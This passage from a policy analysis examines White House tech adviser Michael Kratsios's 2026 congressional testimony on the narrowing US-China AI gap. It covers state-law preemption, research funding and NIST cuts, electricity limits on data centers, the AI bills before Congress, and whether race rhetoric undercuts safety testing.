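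Export controls complicate the sales effort. Kratsios blamed the Biden administration's "disastrous" diffusion rule, which would have limited chip sales to many countries, for leaving the market open to China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally did so in November 2026. But the government never enforced the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so any harm came from customers expecting limits that never took effect. The document that rescinded the rule also added license requirements for chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting rules, but local buyers now face an extra step. The export program is supposed to win customers like these, who can download Chinese open-weight models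 without US approval.

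## From the narrowing gap to laws, funding and infrastructure

Kratsios asked Congress for a national AI law that would limit what states can do, research money, new nuclear reactors, and a review of federal permitting rules. By early December 2026, Congress had provided money but had not passed an AI law. A shrinking lead is a reason to grant these requests only if they would help US companies stay ahead, and the evidence for that is much stronger for adding electricity than for overriding state laws.

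### What he asked for

In his written statement, Kratsios said that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty" and that Congress and the administration must provide it together. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, when Obernolte asked where to draw the line between federal and state rules, Kratsios answered that 50 different sets of AI rules would be "anti-innovation" and listed three kinds of state law that Congress should leave alone: those on child safety, computing and data infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

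The list came from an executive order Trump signed on 11 December 2025. Kratsios wanted existing regulators to keep their own fields, with the Food and Drug Administration still overseeing medical tools that use AI and the Federal Aviation Administration still overseeing drones. He did not want one federal law covering every use of AI, and he called the European Union's AI Act a mistake of that kind.

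Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who helps write spending bills, asked which programs most needed steady funding. Kratsios named the Genesis Mission and demonstration projects for small modular reactors, which are nuclear plants small enough to build largely in a factory. He also asked for policies that would let science agencies share data with Genesis, and for help making the best AI education programs permanent.

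Franklin then asked which laws hold up construction. Kratsios said it "never can hurt" to look at the clean air and clean water laws and at the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. But he said most of the bottlenecks "actually come down to state and local provisions". He sought no new powers over exports, since the administration could already make changes such as the H200 rule without Congress.

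Kratsios thought that states and localities were the main obstacle to building data centers, yet he listed data center rules among the state laws that Congress should leave alone. The national law he wanted would therefore not remove that obstacle.

### Do state laws slow the frontier labs?

Kratsios said that "deep-pocketed" technology companies cope best with a patchwork of state laws and that startups suffer most. Most companies that build frontier models have deep pockets, so his explanation suggests that state laws are not holding them back. If they were, the narrowing gap would be an argument for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

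Suppose complying with every state's AI laws cost $10 million a year. That would be half the budget of a startup with $20 million to spend, but less than a hundredth of 1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. A patchwork of state laws could therefore leave the US with fewer AI companies without bringing China any closer to the best American models. It could still affect the US lead later, if one of the discouraged startups would have become the next frontier developer.

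State laws could do more harm by delaying models than by raising developers' costs. If a state made developers wait two months for approval before releasing a model, the wait would use up most of a three-month lead. But none of the state measures that Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, listed at the hearing would require such a wait. Colorado was trying to stop AI from discriminating in hiring, New York required chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, and Florida was acting against apps that make sexualized images. Only California's measure, on model transparency, was aimed mainly at developers. Federal officials caused the delays of several weeks to American models in the summer of 2026.

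State laws also came too late to explain the narrowing that Kratsios described. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, but it had not taken effect by the end of that year, and California enacted its transparency law for frontier developers in 2025.

The number of proposals has grown since. In June 2026, witnesses told a House committee that legislators had introduced more than 1,700 AI bills across the 50 states (Magnier, 2026, *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told*). Most bills never become law, so that figure is a better indication of the risk of a patchwork of state laws than of the rules companies face today.

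A better argument for a national law is that a developer trains a model in one state and sells it in all of them, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for everybody else. Whether that is acceptable is a question about federalism, and the answer doesn't depend on how far behind Chinese models are.

### Federal money and a privately built frontier

Kratsios told the subcommittee that the US spends about a trillion dollars a year on research and development, and that private companies pay for and carry out roughly 70% of it. The private share is higher at the AI frontier. According to IANS, more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research under the Genesis Mission by July 2026. That is less than 1% of the $650 billion the four large technology companies planned to spend in one year.

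The comparison is slightly unfair because Genesis isn't meant to produce the best general model. Kratsios said its goal is to double the output of American research within a decade, which would take growth of about 7.2% a year. He did not say how he would measure output, and the choice makes a large difference. AI has made papers easier to write, so doubling their number might be easy, while doubling the number of new drugs would be a historic achievement. Success would give the US a valuable lead in using AI for science, but model rankings don't measure that lead.

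Federal research funding affects frontier AI mainly through the people it trains and the ideas it produces, and this takes years. A student who starts a doctorate on a government grant may join a frontier developer five or six years later, so a research budget passed in 2026 could not have affected the gap between the US and China that December.

Over a longer period, the case for research funding is good, because the US has clearly lost ground in research, including most of its lead in top-cited AI papers. Anyone worried about the gap has a reason to protect university research and the agencies that support it. Several Democrats accused the administration of doing the opposite.

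### The cuts, and how Kratsios defended them

Haley Stevens, a Democrat, objected to a proposed $325 million cut at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. She estimated that it would eliminate about 500 jobs, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026). McKenzie's *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (2026) puts the cut at 28%, which implies that NIST's budget was about $1.2 billion.

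Asked a different question, Kratsios said the administration had kept its proposed AI funding consistent while trying to "right size" the budget. That may be true, but it only partly answers Stevens, who argued that the cuts would also weaken cybersecurity standards and manufacturing research, which the AI Action Plan relies on. Kratsios himself wanted NIST to develop the science of measuring AI models and to promote American standards abroad.

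Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who once worked at OSTP, said that NIST had fired more than 400 people and that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had lost over a third of its staff. He asked how these losses fit with the US Tech Force, a new program to bring technologists into government. Kratsios called them "separate issues". He said that more than 35,000 people had shown interest in the Tech Force, that agencies should have the team best suited to their goals, and that he wasn't familiar with the firings at NIST. His answer is less reassuring because the two groups do different work. An engineer on loan from a software company who can improve a government website probably can't replace a scientist who has spent 15 years on measurement.

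The most awkward case for the administration was Smart USA, a semiconductor institute in Durham, North Carolina. Valerie Foushee, who represents the area, said the Commerce Department had cancelled a $285 million investment in the institute the month before. Smart USA used AI and digital twins (detailed computer simulations of equipment) to improve chip manufacturing, and had more than 120 partners, including Nvidia. The AI Action Plan calls for more AI in chip factories. When Foushee asked how the cancellation would help the US compete with China, Kratsios said he didn't know the details and would ask Lutnick. He then pointed to the foreign chipmakers building factories in the US. Those factories may well matter more than one institute, but he didn't explain why the department closed it.

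In July, Kratsios returned to testify before the full science committee and sounded less confident about the American lead. IANS, whose January quotations were not all reliable, quotes him as saying that the US "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that uncertain funding and falling graduate admissions were helping China. Kratsios denied that the White House took part in individual NSF grant decisions and defended its emphasis on research that others can reproduce.

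Three weeks earlier, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, had told another House committee that China had overtaken the US in total research spending. She said the administration had cancelled or frozen more than 7,800 grants. China's total covers every field of research, so it is weak evidence about AI. But it bears on Kratsios's argument, because he presented Genesis as a way to speed up all of American science.

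### Is electricity the limit?

Nick Begich of Alaska asked what was holding back the physical side of AI. Kratsios said that in the US "the growing bottleneck has been power". China generated more than twice as much electricity as the US in 2024, about 10,000 terawatt-hours compared with about 4,400. It also added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, roughly eight times as much as the US added, although most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time.

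The US also has a smaller electricity supply than China, and its data centers use a larger share of it. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, with 45% of that in the US and 25% in China. That was about 4% of American electricity and 1% of Chinese electricity, so doubling data center use would require the US to raise its national output by about 4% and China by about 1%.

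China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power because it lacks chips. AI computing needs both chips and electricity, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit. If American companies owned chips that draw 12 gigawatts but could get only 10 gigawatts of electricity, another two gigawatts would let them run a fifth more computing. But more electricity wouldn't help Chinese companies if they had 10 gigawatts available and owned chips that draw only two. If China ever gets enough chips, it could probably connect them to power sooner than the US could.

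Concern about the gap leads most naturally to the request for more power, but small reactors are a slow way to supply it. Kratsios said the Army expected to have one working at a military facility by 2028, and commercial plants would come later. But the US lead in models in December 2026 was probably a few months. Gas turbines, batteries and quicker connections to the grid could help sooner.

Kratsios also praised federal regulators for allowing "behind-the-meter" generation, in which a power plant feeds a data center directly instead of through the public grid. He said the Biden administration had banned it, which is too strong, since Elon Musk's company xAI was running its own gas turbines at a Memphis data center in 2024, while Biden was president.

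Local resistance to data centers may be as hard to overcome as any engineering problem. Sarah McBride of Delaware said many of her constituents feared higher bills and strained water supplies. Kratsios answered that technology companies should pay for what they build, and cited Microsoft's promise that week to cover all the generation costs of its new data centers. If other companies kept similar promises, states might have less reason to block construction, which would ease the state and local bottleneck without a new federal law.

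### Pressure on the states without a statute

Congress had twice refused to block state AI laws before Kratsios testified. It removed the proposal from a large budget bill in the summer of 2025, after a 99-to-1 Senate vote, and from the annual defense bill that December. Trump then signed his executive order, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the details.

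At the January hearing, Lofgren called the order unconstitutional. She said she would not defend every state law, but that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens while it passed nothing itself. She noted that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also doubted the president's power to do this, and that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose hasty preemption.

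Beyer asked Kratsios what part of the Constitution let the director of OSTP overrule state legislatures. Kratsios replied that the commerce secretary would identify the onerous state laws, in consultation with him, and that the order called for legislation. He was right about the order, but Beyer and Lofgren had asked why the administration should pressure states before Congress had decided anything. Obernolte, who supports preemption, also thought it needed Congress to act.

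The pressure may have worked in Colorado anyway. The Justice Department and xAI challenged the state's AI Act in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mostly on notifying people when AI is in use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's politicians had their own doubts about the original act, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

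In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law can override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. An administration can discourage states in these ways, but a company that wants to know which rules will apply in three years would still prefer a statute.

### What Congress did with the requests

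The White House sent its recommendations on 20 March 2026. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counts 27 of them in a four-page document that Kratsios and Sacks prepared. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that earlier White House AI documents had mostly set out strategy, while this one explicitly asked Congress to legislate.

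The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when somebody else misuses a model. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection and their zoning powers over data centers. The framework also called for faster federal permits and protection for household electricity bills, and opposed any new federal AI regulator. It did not mention China, the Genesis Mission or small reactors. It appealed to "national competitiveness" but gave no evidence that state laws had reduced it.

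Republicans did not agree on the details. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had published her own draft two days earlier, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) found that it differed from the White House's version on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn's draft would also have repealed Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and put existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group thought it did too little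 about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

To attract more votes in Congress, the White House offered to pair a block on state AI laws with national rules on children's online safety, digital replicas of real people and age verification (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). The offer suggests that competition with China was not persuading enough members by itself.

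On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and Franklin introduced part of the June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It would also bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reports, a far narrower limit than the White House had asked for.

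Trahan went further on 19 November and called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and California allowed only five, ordinary preemption would apply the 15-day limit everywhere, while floor preemption would let California keep its five-day limit. Floor preemption would guarantee every American a minimum level of protection, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which Kratsios wanted to end.

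The midterm elections earlier that month strengthened Trahan's position. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then expires, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

| Request or bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National law limiting state AI laws | Not law |
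| Great American AI Act | Still a draft, apart from the section that became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House, but not law |
| CREATE AI Act (shared computing power for researchers) | Does not appear to have become law |
| Genesis Act (a legal basis for the Genesis Mission) | Does not appear to have become law, though the mission continues under an executive order |
| 2026 money for energy research and small reactors | Law since January |
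| Proposed 28% cut to NIST | Congress kept funding roughly level |

The House passed an energy spending bill the week before the January hearing. It provided $8.4 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science and just under $1.8 billion for small and advanced reactor projects, and Trump signed the package that contained it on 23 January. Congress gave Kratsios the reactor money he wanted but rejected the NIST cut he had defended. Since it wrote the bill before he spoke, his remarks about the gap can't have influenced either decision much.

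### Does talk of a race discourage safety rules?

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked Kratsios how he was planning for AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios said the government should fund research on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven" could do more harm than good. Beyer later warned that what is still theoretical could soon become real.

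Critics of race language worry that it makes every precaution seem to help the rival. A month-long safety test uses an eighth of an eight-month lead but a third of a three-month one. An official who keeps saying that the lead is disappearing will find it harder to defend the test. The "very obvious" lead that Kratsios described to Webster would be a reason to think that the US has time for the test.

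The usual reply is that a country that falls behind has to follow rules written by others. Kratsios's Huawei story supports this for technical standards, because buyers tend to adopt the standards of the products they already own. But influence over rules doesn't depend only on having the best models. The European Union has no developer as advanced as the American leaders, yet Kratsios still complained about its AI Act because American companies want to sell there.

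The administration became more cautious during 2026 but still described AI as a race. In August it finalized a voluntary system for testing frontier models, though CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published the framework. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of these measures is legally binding, and a company that thought it was losing its lead could stop complying.

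Testing may also shrink the US lead by less than the length of the delay. If Chinese developers learn partly from the answers of released American models, delaying an American release by a month also delays part of their progress. The US would lose the full month only to a rival that needed nothing from its models. Many supporters of the race view take accusations of distillation seriously, but those accusations are also a reason to think that the US has room for some caution.
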